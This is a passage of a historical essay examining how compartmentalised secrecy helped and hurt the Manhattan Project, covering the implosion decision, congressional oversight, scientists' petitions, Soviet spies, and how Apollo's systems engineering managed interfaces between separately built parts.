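These figures describe the arrangement once it had settled. Before then, the plants were coming into service a section at a time, and the best use of each batch kept changing. Atomic Archive credits Nichols with coordinating the complicated feed schedule during the winter of 1944–45. K-25 could produce more uranium at a lower concentration or less at a higher one. The right setting depended on what the calutrons could do with its output that month, so a manager who knew only K-25 could not have chosen it. If he had been told to make the purest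 product he could, he might have met his target while slowing down the bomb.

Oppenheimer was well placed to see this because his laboratory needed finished uranium, whichever plant had enriched it. Abelson understood thermal diffusion better but did not have Y-12's production figures or K-25's construction schedule. The project was also late to run the plants in series. Ord says that doing so greatly improved efficiency, but that the project realised "very late in the war" that each method worked best over a different range of enrichment. The benefit from S-50 alone was modest. One estimate is that it brought the Hiroshima bomb forward by about a week. Groves wrote afterwards that if he had appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion, he would have started sooner and built a bigger plant.

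### The plutonium bomb that would not work

While Groves was deciding to build S-50, Los Alamos was learning that its plan for the plutonium bomb was impossible. The laboratory had expected to use the gun method for both uranium and plutonium, driving two pieces together to make one large enough to explode. This takes a small fraction of a second, but a chain reaction is much faster. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces are fully together, the material heats up and blows itself apart with very little force.

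The first specks of plutonium came from cyclotrons, and tests on them suggested that a fast enough gun would work. In the spring of 1944 Los Alamos began to receive plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist who led one of the laboratory's groups, found that it gave off far more neutrons than the cyclotron samples. Plutonium in a reactor is exposed to neutrons for a long time, and some of its atoms absorb one and become plutonium-240, which often splits on its own. The much larger reactors at Hanford would expose their plutonium for longer and make the problem worse.

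Segrè's measurement showed that the plutonium gun would fail, but the project still had to decide what to do about it. It could have tried to remove the plutonium-240, but that would have been even harder than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which had required most of Oak Ridge. The two uranium isotopes differ in weight by three units, while plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 differ by only one. Groves could also have given up on plutonium and relied on uranium, but Hanford was nearly finished, and Oak Ridge was unlikely to produce enough uranium for more than one bomb by the summer of 1945.

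The remaining possibility was implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it from every side at once. The squeeze is fast enough to finish before stray neutrons can start the chain reaction too early. A small group at Los Alamos had worked on the idea since 1943, but its test explosions tended to crush metal unevenly, and nobody knew whether the problem could be solved.

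On 17 July 1944 Oppenheimer met Groves, Conant and Compton in Chicago, and they agreed to drop the plutonium gun. To choose implosion, they needed knowledge from at least four places: what Segrè had measured, how fast a gun could fire, how much uranium Oak Ridge would deliver and how far the implosion experiments had got. Segrè could not have made the choice from his own results alone. A reactor engineer at Hanford would not have known there was a choice to make, because his plant was about to produce the plutonium he had promised.

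The decision also affected the chemists who purified plutonium. They had been trying to remove nearly all light elements, which release neutrons when plutonium's radiation strikes them. Now that the plutonium itself was giving off too many neutrons for a gun-type bomb, extreme purity no longer served a purpose, and Oppenheimer told Groves the next day that the intensive effort could stop. A chemist told only to reach a purity target would have kept working toward it until someone with a wider view cancelled it.

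In August, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion. He created one division for the physics of the new weapon, under Robert Bacher, and another for its explosives, under George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who had joined the laboratory that year. Parsons remained responsible for the uranium gun, which still worked as planned, and for turning both designs into weapons an aircraft could carry. Scientists moved between groups, and the laboratory hired many more people. The open colloquium probably made the change easier, since people who had worked on other problems already knew what implosion was and why it was difficult.

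Eleven months later the laboratory tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert. Ord notes that the project completed its first uranium bomb and its first plutonium bomb within three days of each other, although the two had required completely different processes. If the project had fixed its division of work in 1943 and never changed it, it would probably have produced a great deal of plutonium but no bomb that could use it.

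### Money, Congress and the president

Groves and his colleagues could change course this quickly partly because few outsiders were able to object. Atomic Archive calls secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let the project's leaders act "with little regard for normal peacetime political considerations". Groves could count on funding as long as the White House supported him.

Nichols said in a 1965 interview with the writer Stephane Groueff (online at the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History) that the War Department placed the project's funds inside much larger items in its regular budget. He could remember the name of only one, "Expediting Production". Congress voted for the items, but only a few members knew that part of the money was for the project. The War Department's budget officer also knew, as did Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who approved the sums.

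By Nichols's account, Stimson personally informed three members of the House and three of the Senate. He briefed the House leaders in February 1944 and the Senate leaders that June. By then the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford were well under way, so the briefings came too late for Congress to help decide whether to build them. The leaders could have tried to cut off funding, but they had no independent staff with clearance to check what Stimson told them.

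Nichols normally kept enough money on hand to cover the project's commitments and the cost of shutting it down, but not enough to finish it. The government could therefore have cancelled the bomb at almost any point without leaving contractors unpaid. But the people who could have given that order, Roosevelt and Stimson, had backed the project from the beginning. Nichols thought they did not need to understand the choice between uranium and plutonium. They wanted to know whether the country's best scientists believed a bomb was possible, and what it would do.

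The managers were unsure of their legal authority. Nichols recalled that "we operated for two years without ever finding out what authority we had". They assumed it was adequate and kept signing contracts. The question became pressing when DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran Hanford, wanted copies of the government's authority in its files. Congress had investigated DuPont as a munitions maker after the First World War, so the company wanted a record. Nichols and Groves looked for the papers but did not have enough to satisfy DuPont.

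On 17 April 1944 Patterson gave Groves essentially all the wartime contracting powers of the Secretary of War, backdated to 1 September 1942. Groves passed part of this authority to Nichols, who could approve contracts of up to $5 million. Larger contracts needed Groves's approval, and the two men reviewed the earlier large ones so that Groves could formally approve them. This basic legal check came about because a supplier was worried about its reputation; no official had insisted on it.

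Harry Truman came closest to investigating the project from outside. As a senator from Missouri, he led a committee that looked for waste and fraud in war spending, and its staff noticed the huge construction work in Washington State. Records of a telephone call in June 1943 show that Stimson asked Truman to leave the plant alone. Stimson said it was part of an important secret development that he personally knew about, and Truman agreed. When the committee asked again in March 1944, Stimson refused. Nichols remembered that Roosevelt asked Truman to "lay off". Roosevelt may have done so too, but Nichols was recalling this two decades later and had not been part of the conversation.

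Truman did not receive a full account of the project even after he became vice president in January 1945. He learned the details only after Roosevelt died on 12 April and he became president. Stimson and Groves, the two officials most committed to the project, briefed him on 25 April. The project was almost complete by then, and the bombing of Hiroshima was less than four months away.

A few members of Congress did inspect the project that spring. Albert Engel, a Republican from Michigan, and some of his colleagues questioned its latest request, which Nichols remembered as another $600 million or $800 million. As a compromise, members of the subcommittee responsible for military spending visited the plants at Oak Ridge and held a secret hearing there. By then, the government had already spent most of the money.

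Nichols had benefited from this secrecy as much as anyone, but he doubted that a democracy could hide a project costing hundreds of millions of dollars except during a war, and he added that "you should not be permitted to".

### Objections from inside

With Congress mostly uninformed, the scientists building the bomb were the people best able to question it. Many had joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. They did not know that the Military Policy Committee had discussed where to use the first bomb as early as 5 May 1943. Arjun Makhijani, who studied the declassified records, concludes from what he calls fragmentary evidence that senior planners were already thinking of Japanese forces as the likely target. Even a physicist who had a white badge and attended every colloquium could know all about the weapon but be mistaken about its intended target.

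Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944. In a 1985 essay, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home.

Security officers had a file accusing Rotblat of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Rotblat says he disproved the accusations but had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and left on Christmas Eve. He published his account of the dinner from memory forty years later, long after Groves had died. Still, the condition he describes, which let him stop working on the bomb but kept him from using his departure to start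 an argument about it, fits the project's other rules.

The most organized opposition came from Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. Its scientists knew about the bomb, and they had time to think about what would come next because they had finished most of their work on Hanford's reactors. In June 1945 a committee of seven, led by the German-born chemist and physicist James Franck, completed a report on the bomb's political consequences. The committee included Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium, and Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had helped to start the American programme.

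The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the science secret for long, so a surprise attack on Japan would give the country a brief advantage and make it much harder to persuade other governments to accept international control. It recommended showing the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island before anyone considered using it on Japan.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June and tried to see Stimson, but had to leave it with Stimson's office. In an attached letter, Compton said that the report had neglected the lives an early end to the war might save. A panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Compton, then considered the question of a demonstration. The panel was advising the Interim Committee, Stimson's new group on atomic policy. Atomic Archive lists Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary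 of State, among the committee's members. The panel replied that it could not suggest a technical demonstration likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that Truman saw the report.

The panel's members had a broader view of the project than Franck's group did, which was a reason to consult them, but they had also led its main laboratories. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, was the one dissenter on the Interim Committee. He too could object only because he had been told about the bomb, and he wrote at the end of June that Japan should receive some warning a few days before an attack.

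Szilard tried to reach the president directly. In May the White House had sent him to Byrnes, who was not persuaded. In July Szilard circulated a petition among the Chicago scientists. The final version, dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its terms for surrender and Japan had knowingly refused them. It asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities even then. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. Scientists at the Oak Ridge laboratory that had built the pilot reactor collected more than sixty signatures for their own petition. Szilard also sent his petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, but Teller did not circulate it and later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it.

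Szilard sent the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, while Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, and Truman apparently never read it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. Everyone who handled the petition on its way up had helped run the project, and secrecy rules prevented the signers from appealing to Congress or the newspapers.

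The signers did not speak for all the scientists. In July, the Chicago laboratory's director, Farrington Daniels, polled 150 of its staff. Of these, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 26% preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, and 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Only 11% wanted to withhold the bomb from the war. The most popular option was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration" could mean an attack on a real target.

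Knowing the purpose did not make people object, either. Staff at Los Alamos knew more about the weapon than those at Chicago did but organized less opposition, perhaps because they were working to finish a bomb within weeks and trusted Oppenheimer to represent them in Washington. But people who had never heard of the weapon could not sign a petition about it. The calutron operators, pipefitters and clerks greatly outnumbered the scientists, and some might have had strong views about bombing a city. Many learned what they had been working on only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

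## What did secrecy between compartments cost the project?

Secrecy kept workers from objecting to the bomb, but it also kept them from recognising dangers that only people in other compartments understood. Because they didn't know what their work was for, they also had little reason to look for better ways of doing it. Scientists complained about this during the war and for decades afterwards, though most of those who told the stories were trying to prove a point.

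### Enriched uranium at Oak Ridge

The clearest case concerns safety and comes from *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman's reminiscence from long after the war. Chemists at Oak Ridge were learning to measure how much uranium-235 their product contained. They kept getting it wrong despite instructions from Los Alamos, so Segrè insisted on going to watch them work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but eventually let him go.

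At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would. They were astonished when he asked whether it would explode.

The Army had considered the risk of an accidental chain reaction. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb would need, which Feynman remembers as about 20 kilograms, and they knew the plant would never hold that much at once. But they did not know that this figure didn't apply to uranium in water. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, so by Feynman's account a hundredth as much material could start a chain reaction in a solution.

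Feynman says at one point that the reaction would have given off radiation and killed people nearby, and at another that the plant would have blown up. The first account is closer to what happens when a solution starts a chain reaction by accident.

Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, one group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. Feynman then flew to Oak Ridge with the results and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so a storekeeper could have kept each room within its limit and still stored too much uranium close together.

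The simple remedies were to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and to space the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that nobody could follow such rules without understanding them. He added, in a sentence Oppenheimer had given him for the purpose, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

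Feynman told the meeting why too much uranium in one place is dangerous, why slow neutrons increase the danger, and how cadmium absorbs them. This was elementary at Los Alamos, but his listeners had never heard it. They set up small groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant that would handle the enriched uranium, so that no single stuck valve could let the material build up.

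A few months later two engineers took Feynman through the blueprints. He could not read them and was too embarrassed to say so. To find out whether a certain symbol meant a valve, he pointed at one and asked what would happen if it got stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and told him he was absolutely right, because he had pointed to a real fault by luck. Feynman tells this as a joke against himself, but it also supports what he had told the colonel. The engineers recognized the fault because they now knew what a stuck valve could do. Rules for storing boxes would not have helped them, since the plant did not exist yet.

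Feynman is the only witness to most of this story, and he is its hero. *Searching for a response* (2019), a study of his wartime work on amplifiers, also describes Oppenheimer sending him to Oak Ridge to prevent such accidents, which supports his account of the mission but not of the conversation with the colonel. Even in Feynman's account, the Army did not lift secrecy for everyone at the plant. Oppenheimer had given him the names of technical people who had to attend the meeting, and the others there were senior managers and officers. The workers pushing the container may have been given a new rule without the reason for it.

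Other operators worked under similar limits. W. K. MacCready, who helped start up a chemical separations plant, recalls in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that one of the challenging things about the job was that he and his colleagues could not tell the operators what any of the chemicals were. His remark is evidence that the secrecy was inconvenient. It is not evidence that anyone was injured, though the operators' ignorance could plausibly have hurt someone.

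### The computing group at Los Alamos

Feynman's other story is about speed. Los Alamos predicted how an implosion would behave using IBM punched-card machines, which businesses normally used for accounting. One machine multiplied, another added and others sorted or copied. Operators carried a deck of cards from machine to machine through a cycle of about a dozen steps. Each cycle advanced the simulated implosion by one small interval of time.

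Most of the operators belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical training. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. According to Feynman, they solved three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission from the security officers for Feynman to give the operators a lecture on what the laboratory was doing, and they solved nine problems in the next three months, which is nine times the earlier rate. Feynman says the group was nearly ten times as fast, and that "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

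His own account doesn't quite support the figure or the explanation. Later, he has a colleague saying the group is finishing nearly two problems a month, which would make the improvement about sixfold. Several other things had also changed.

*The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives totals close to Feynman's, with less than one problem a month, then twelve between April and July 1945. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that the time for one problem fell from three months to about three weeks. Both accounts draw partly on Feynman's recollections, so they are only partly independent of his.

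Much of the gain came from running several problems at once. At first the operators sent one problem around the room at a time, which left some machines idle. They then put each problem on cards of a different colour, so they could run two or three at once without mixing them up. If they had three problems in progress and finished three each month, each one took about a month instead of three months. On those figures, running problems side by side accounts for a factor of three, and faster work on each problem accounts for the remaining factor of three.

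The group also got better machines in November 1944, when it started using special multipliers that could handle three numbers at once. Two of these machines could also divide. The group had a new supervisor too, as Archer writes that Feynman took over in January 1945 from Stanley Frankel, the physicist who set up the system. Frankel had become so absorbed in making one machine print tables of arctangents that he stopped managing anybody, so almost any attentive supervisor would have got more out of the group. The operators had also had a year's practice, and by the spring they were working towards the first test of the bomb.

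The likely date of the lecture counts in Feynman's favour. Archer thinks he probably gave it in March 1945, when the group completed no problems. By then the new multipliers had been running for four months and Feynman had been in charge for two, so neither had been enough. The argument would be weaker if he gave the lecture in January or February.

It is also unclear what the operators gained from the lecture. They invented the coloured cards after hearing it, but they could have seen without it that machines were standing idle. Their cleverest idea came shortly before the test, when the laboratory needed a prediction for the final design within about a month. Normally, when they found an error, they had to repeat the work. They noticed that a wrong number on one card affected only the nearby cards in the next cycle, and spread a little further in each cycle after that. So they took about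 ten cards from around the error and ran them separately. The small deck went through the machines faster than the full deck of fifty, so they could replace the bad cards when it caught up, and they finished in time.

To do this, they had to understand the calculation, but they did not have to know it was about a bomb. The lecture may have helped mainly because it gave them a reason to care. Feynman remembers them saying "We're fighting a war!" and working through the night without supervision. He explained the purpose of the work and the meaning of the numbers in the same talk, so nobody can separate the two effects.

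The hand-computing group is the closest thing to a comparison. Its members, at most about 25 people, used desk calculators, and Lewis says nobody told them the purpose of the work. Mary Frankel, their first supervisor, wrote out every step on a form. In a race against the punched-card machines, they kept pace for about two days and fell behind only when they got tired. They continued to serve the whole laboratory until the end of the war. Some were married to senior scientists and may have guessed a good deal. Still, like the calutron operators, they seem to have done well without the official explanation, and nobody relied on them to redesign the procedure.

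### Szilard's case against compartments

Szilard thought the damage went far beyond one room of operators. In February 1944 he prepared *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), a set of notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush. He wrote the notes while the events were going on, which gives them one advantage over Feynman's stories.

Szilard's main example dates from before the Army took over the project. In the autumn of 1940 the government stopped groups working on related parts of the uranium problem from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission, while the chemist Harold Urey was studying how to separate uranium-235. Szilard says he and Fermi had already made the relevant measurements, but because they had too little contact with Urey, none of them realised that separated uranium-235 could make a bomb small enough to use. The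 British government, whose physicists had been free to discuss both subjects together, pointed this out in mid-1941.

On Szilard's dates, the rule delayed the Americans by eight or nine months if they would otherwise have had the idea at once, which is a generous assumption. Ord notes that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, worked out in February 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. The Columbia groups had missed this, even though they could still talk to each other then. Ord also offers another explanation for the delay in 1941. The American uranium committee was badly run and short of money, and its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed the British report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. As Szilard said, information failed to reach the people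 who needed it, but Briggs may have been more to blame than the rule.

Szilard also believed that the project would have had faster and cheaper ways of separating uranium if more scientists had known enough to look for them, though he admitted that nobody could say what they would have invented. Some evidence suggests that a better method was possible at the time. The Military Policy Committee dropped the centrifuge in 1942, but after the war it became about fifty times as efficient as the other methods, and Ord writes that small teams achieved this with engineering techniques that already existed. However, Ord thinks the wartime teams failed because they settled on a basic design too early. Soviet and British teams also gave up on centrifuges, so American compartments cannot fully explain the failure.

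Szilard's estimates of lost months often concern the scientists' lack of authority rather than secrecy. He says the project lost four months because the Army gave the job of building the plutonium plants to Stone & Webster, which the Chicago scientists considered incapable of it, and five because a committee moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. The scientists knew about both decisions and thought them wrong, but had no authority to change them. More openness would not have saved those nine months unless somebody in Washington had also been willing to listen.

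Szilard's best evidence about compartments is what people in Chicago called the "question-answer game". DuPont was designing the Hanford reactors and sent the Chicago laboratory separate questions, such as what distance between two reactors would be safe. The scientists had no idea what each extra mile would cost, so they made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered ten miles. By his account, DuPont spaced the reactors accordingly, on a site that needed 180 miles of road and 160 miles of railway. If DuPont had asked for a reasonable compromise between safety, materials and time, he says, the answer would have been very different. The scientists had done what the question required, and the same thing can happen whenever somebody divides a design into bounded tasks and asks for each answer separately.

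Szilard had a personal stake in his complaint, because one of the alternatives he says were neglected, a reactor cooled with bismuth, was his own proposal. He also gave the Hanford reactors and the K-25 plant hardly better than even chances of working, and both worked. He did support some secrecy, and in 1939 and 1940 he pressed reluctant colleagues to stop publishing their results. He wanted to keep information from Germany while letting scientists inside the project share it.

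Groves thought that compartments saved time, but he was no more neutral than Szilard. He had enforced the rules and had long distrusted Szilard, who criticized them. When security officers recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard in June 1943, Groves replied that the investigation should continue "despite the barrenness of the results", according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

Histories of the project had emphasised the scientists' brilliance, especially at Los Alamos. In a reassessment fifty years after the bombings, the historian Goldberg accepted Groves's view that the scientists' work was one part of a much larger whole. A secrecy rule that frustrated physicists would not have delayed the bomb if the project was waiting for a building or a shipment of pumps. Ord puts all the theoretical and practical science at only 8% of the project's cost, and about two thirds of the labour went into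 construction.

But the scientists' share of the project's cost understates how much could depend on them. Ord himself notes that good scientists were scarce and that no government could have found many more during the war. When Los Alamos had to abandon the plutonium gun, extra construction workers would not have helped. Groves was probably right about most of the people on the project, and Szilard about a small number whose mistakes could do it serious harm. The late adoption of Abelson's thermal diffusion is a milder example of the same thing. These examples are not enough to estimate the total harm from secrecy, and Szilard's claim that compartments delayed the project by many months remains his opinion.

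### What the spies took

Groves's stronger argument for compartments was that they limited what any one person could leak. Soviet espionage tested this. Ord, who relies mainly on the historian Richard Rhodes, lists these spies among the most important:

| Spy | Position | What he passed |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Very detailed documents on the implosion bomb |
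| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | A detailed description of the implosion bomb, and ways to purify plutonium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos from August 1944 | Details of the explosive lenses and the initiator |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge from 1944 | Details of initiators, and possibly other things |

The lenses were shaped explosives that directed the blast inwards, and the initiator was a small device that released neutrons at the right moment. Greenglass worked on the lenses and mostly passed on what a machinist could see, while Fuchs could explain how the parts worked together. So a narrower job limited what a spy could give away, even inside Los Alamos. Koval fits this pattern less well, because he worked at a uranium site but passed on details of a weapon part. He was a radiation officer, a job that presumably required him to go into many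 buildings and know what was in them.

Spies got their most detailed information from Los Alamos because the project had brought its knowledge of the weapon together there. The government's effort to keep implosion secret shows how valuable this information was. The Smyth Report, which the government published on 12 August 1945, openly described much of the work on uranium separation, reactors and plutonium but left out implosion. Greenglass passed on his information about the implosion lenses in September, and Fuchs sent his detailed account of the implosion bomb in October.

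Fuchs was also well liked. When his wife was dying in Albuquerque, Feynman drove there in a car he had borrowed from Fuchs, a friend from his dormitory. He later learned that Fuchs had used the same car to take secrets to Santa Fe.

Estimates of the total time that leaks saved the Soviet Union are usually one to two years, but it is harder to say which leak saved the most. Rhodes chose two years, mainly because Soviet scientists learned in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, when they might otherwise have learned it in August 1945. Ord tentatively names Fuchs as the source, but Fuchs was then still working on the British programme and had not seen Los Alamos. Compartments can protect thousands of pages of design better than a single idea like this one, which can be passed on in a sentence.

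Compartments also could not protect the summaries that leaders needed. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, did not work in a laboratory, but in September 1941 he sent Moscow a summary of the British report that Briggs had filed away. Soviet officials may have had it slightly before the American scientists did.

Stricter rules at Los Alamos might have limited what Fuchs and Hall could steal by reducing what they heard about other groups' work. But any physicist who helped invent implosion had to know a great deal about it, whatever the rules. Without open discussion, the laboratory might not have finished the design.

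The record of known spies also makes the compartments elsewhere look more effective than they were. Historians know only about the spies who were exposed, and Soviet recruiters had good reason to concentrate on people with valuable knowledge. Recruiters usually appealed to the good of the world instead of offering money. That could work on a physicist who knew about the bomb and worried about one country owning it, but it is hard to see how it could have worked on a calutron operator who thought she was making a catalyst.

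### Judging without a comparison project

It is hard to judge what compartments cost the Manhattan Project by comparing it with other countries' wartime programmes, because secrecy was only one of many differences between them. British physicists talked freely and had the crucial idea first, but Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says Germany had many small teams and no central committee in charge of them. Some of those teams reached the same conclusions as the Americans, but nobody combined their work, and they had far less money. The Soviet programme was so loosely guarded that when a visiting physicist got lost in Moscow, a child told him the laboratory was over the fence, "where they're making the atomic bomb". But the Soviets also had the stolen American design.

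The remaining evidence is individual cases, nearly all of them told by people defending their own part in events. These accounts differ about how much harm compartments did, but they are fairly consistent about which kinds of work they harmed. At Oak Ridge, the people storing uranium did not know to ask about water. The Chicago scientists did not know what their ten miles would cost. In both cases, people needed a fact from another compartment but had no way of knowing that it mattered, so letting them request whatever their jobs required would not have helped. Secrecy also seems to have made it harder to improve a procedure, though the evidence for that is weaker because so much else changed in the computing group. It seems to have done very little harm to people following a procedure that somebody else had tested.

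The Oak Ridge case deserves the most weight because its mechanism is ordinary physics that anyone can check, even if Feynman's account of what he told the colonel is inaccurate. It also shows how little the staff had to learn to work safely. Feynman explained how neutrons behave in water, in cadmium and in a stack of boxes, and the engineers could then redesign their plant without knowing how to build the bomb.

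## How did Apollo make separately built parts work together?

Apollo's engineers could ask questions that would have got an Oak Ridge operator into trouble, but they could still miss important facts. Grumman built the lunar module in New York, North American built the command and service modules in California, and neither company's engineers could know everything about the other's spacecraft. NASA managed this problem through systems engineering, which involves specifying a whole system, dividing it into parts, controlling the interfaces between them and testing the assembled result.

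### Methods from the missile programmes

The historian Stephen Johnson, in *The Secret of Apollo*, traces NASA's methods to the Air Force's ballistic missile programs. Early missiles often failed for reasons that no single specialist could fix. Engine vibration, for example, could crack a structural joint or shake an electrical connection loose, so it concerned three kinds of engineer. Many other failures happened at the interfaces between parts, often from causes as trivial as a mismatched connector or a difference in voltage. In the late 1950s missiles were failing more than half the time, and Congress began to question the Air Force's methods. The Air Force and its contractors responded with heavier testing and tighter control over design changes.

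Some of these ideas went back to the Manhattan Project. In 1949 the Air Force's scientific advisers looked to it, and to Germany's V-2 rocket, for lessons on organizing large new technologies. They concluded that some engineers should concentrate on the entire system and that project officers needed more authority. They took central direction from the Manhattan Project, but not secrecy.

George Mueller, an engineer who had worked on Air Force missiles, took charge of human spaceflight at NASA in September 1963. He brought in Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme, and Phillips became director of Apollo in 1964. Phillips's office had separate directorates for systems engineering, testing, operations, programme control, and reliability and quality. Mueller had the NASA centres set up matching offices, so a test manager in Houston could deal directly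 with a counterpart in Washington.

The centres were used to running their own affairs. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the rocket, the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston for the spacecraft and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida for the launch. In the autumn of 1963 Mueller told Marshall to fly the Saturn V rocket with every stage working on its first flight. Marshall's engineers, under Wernher von Braun, normally proved one stage before adding the next, and many of them thought the plan reckless. Mueller thought that flying dummy stages would use up too many rockets and too much time. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, as Apollo 4, and performed almost perfectly. The second, Apollo 6, had major failures caused by defects that had not shown up on the first, so one good flight had not proved the design.

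An earlier dispute was about who should do the integration. In February 1962 NASA headquarters chose General Electric to analyse how the whole vehicle fitted together, assess its reliability and supply equipment for checking it before launch. The centres considered integration their own job and did not want one contractor inspecting other contractors' work and reporting to Washington. General Electric needed the centres' cooperation to get information, and its role shrank to checkout equipment and supporting analysis.

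The Europa rocket shows what can happen when an integrator lacks authority. Britain, France, West Germany and other European countries each built a part of it, and a small central office had to fit the parts together. According to Johnson, this office could not award contracts or direct the engineering, and the member governments gave it as little of the necessary data as they could. When the Germans and Italians first connected their sections, the joining rings had different diameters. Every flight that used more than one stage failed, and interface problems caused all but one of those failures. Management was not the only difference from Apollo, since Europa also lacked Apollo's political backing. But national rivalry had produced something close to the Manhattan Project's compartmentalization, and nobody on Europa had Groves's power to look across the compartments.

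### From requirements to the launch pad

NASA's *Apollo Spacecraft Program Management Systems* describes how the agency controlled the spacecraft's design, starting with its requirements. Engineers in Houston wrote the general specifications, and North American proposed a design concept to meet them. NASA's managers examined the concept at a preliminary design review before the company began detailed design. They held a critical design review once the company had released 90 to 95% of its engineering drawings. After that, any change to a drawing required formal approval.

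NASA divided the vehicle into rocket stages and spacecraft modules that different companies could build. George Low, who managed the spacecraft programme in Houston from April 1967, thought it important to have as few connections as possible between complicated pieces of hardware. He explained in *What Made Apollo a Success?* that this let two organizations work "on their own hardware relatively independently".

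His example was the joint between the rocket and the spacecraft. Only about 100 wires crossed it, and most of them belonged to the system that detected emergencies. The designers could have used fewer, but they duplicated some circuits for safety. They also required electrical power to come from the module or stage where it would be used. For instance, if the rocket failed during launch, relays in the rocket could fire the motor that pulled the crew clear, but the current came from the spacecraft's batteries. A change to the rocket's power supply therefore could not leave the motor without electricity.

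Low said that one person could fully understand this interface and deal with the effects of a change on either side. With ten times as many wires, he guessed, NASA would have needed a hundred or even a thousand times as many people. He gave no calculation, but counting pairs of wires makes the lower figure plausible. A hundred wires form 4,950 possible pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, about a hundred times as many. This count exaggerates the work because most pairs never affect each other, though somebody still has to find out which pairs are safe to ignore. The joint between the command and service module and the lunar module had only 36 wires, by NASA's count.

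Besides wiring, heat and vibration could cause trouble at a joint, because they pass between parts even when no one intends it. NASA's engineers therefore wrote interface control documents (ICDs), which recorded everything that two groups had agreed about a boundary. The *Apollo Inter-Center ICD Management Procedure* (1969) covers the physical fit of the parts; the loads, fluids and signals passing between them; the shock and heat that one could impose on another; and the order in which people assembled, tested and operated them.

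Once two centres had agreed on such a document, neither could change it alone. A panel with members from the centres worked out the details of any change. Each centre's board then normally had to act on it within fifteen working days, and a board at headquarters settled disagreements. No more than six approved changes could accumulate before someone had to issue a revised version, so engineers did not have to piece together the current agreement from a stack of amendments.

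Marshall kept the approved documents in a central store and issued a monthly log of them. Each centre decided who received copies automatically, and others could request them. If staff doubted that a requester had a "need-to-know", they referred the request to a representative of the centre concerned. NASA had kept a version of Groves's rule, but an engineer who read the log could at least discover that an agreement existed and ask to see it, whereas the people storing uranium at Oak Ridge had no such list.

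After the critical design review, a rule called configuration control barred anyone from changing an approved design until a board had judged the effect on every other part. There were several levels of review. Beech Aircraft, which made the spacecraft's oxygen tanks, and North American each had a board, and NASA had panels at North American's factory and in Houston. Low's board considered changes that affected an interface between panels, altered the spacecraft's mass, added more than $300,000 to a contract or changed a delivery date.

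Low's board met 90 times between June 1967 and July 1969. It considered 1,697 changes, or about nineteen per meeting, approved 1,341 and rejected 356. The approval rate of about four in five understates how strict the process was, since Low wrote that only changes considered mandatory for flight safety reached the board. The 356 rejected changes had all passed an earlier review.

The board included the heads of Houston's technical departments and the contractors' programme managers, and it heard from astronauts, doctors and engineers. Low made the final decision. The board reviewed a completely new hatch and a small piece of plastic for the inside of an astronaut's ballpoint pen in equal technical detail. Low assumed any change was undesirable, since it made earlier tests less relevant and could have effects far beyond those the engineers had identified. He later found few decisions he would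 have made differently, although he was judging his own board.

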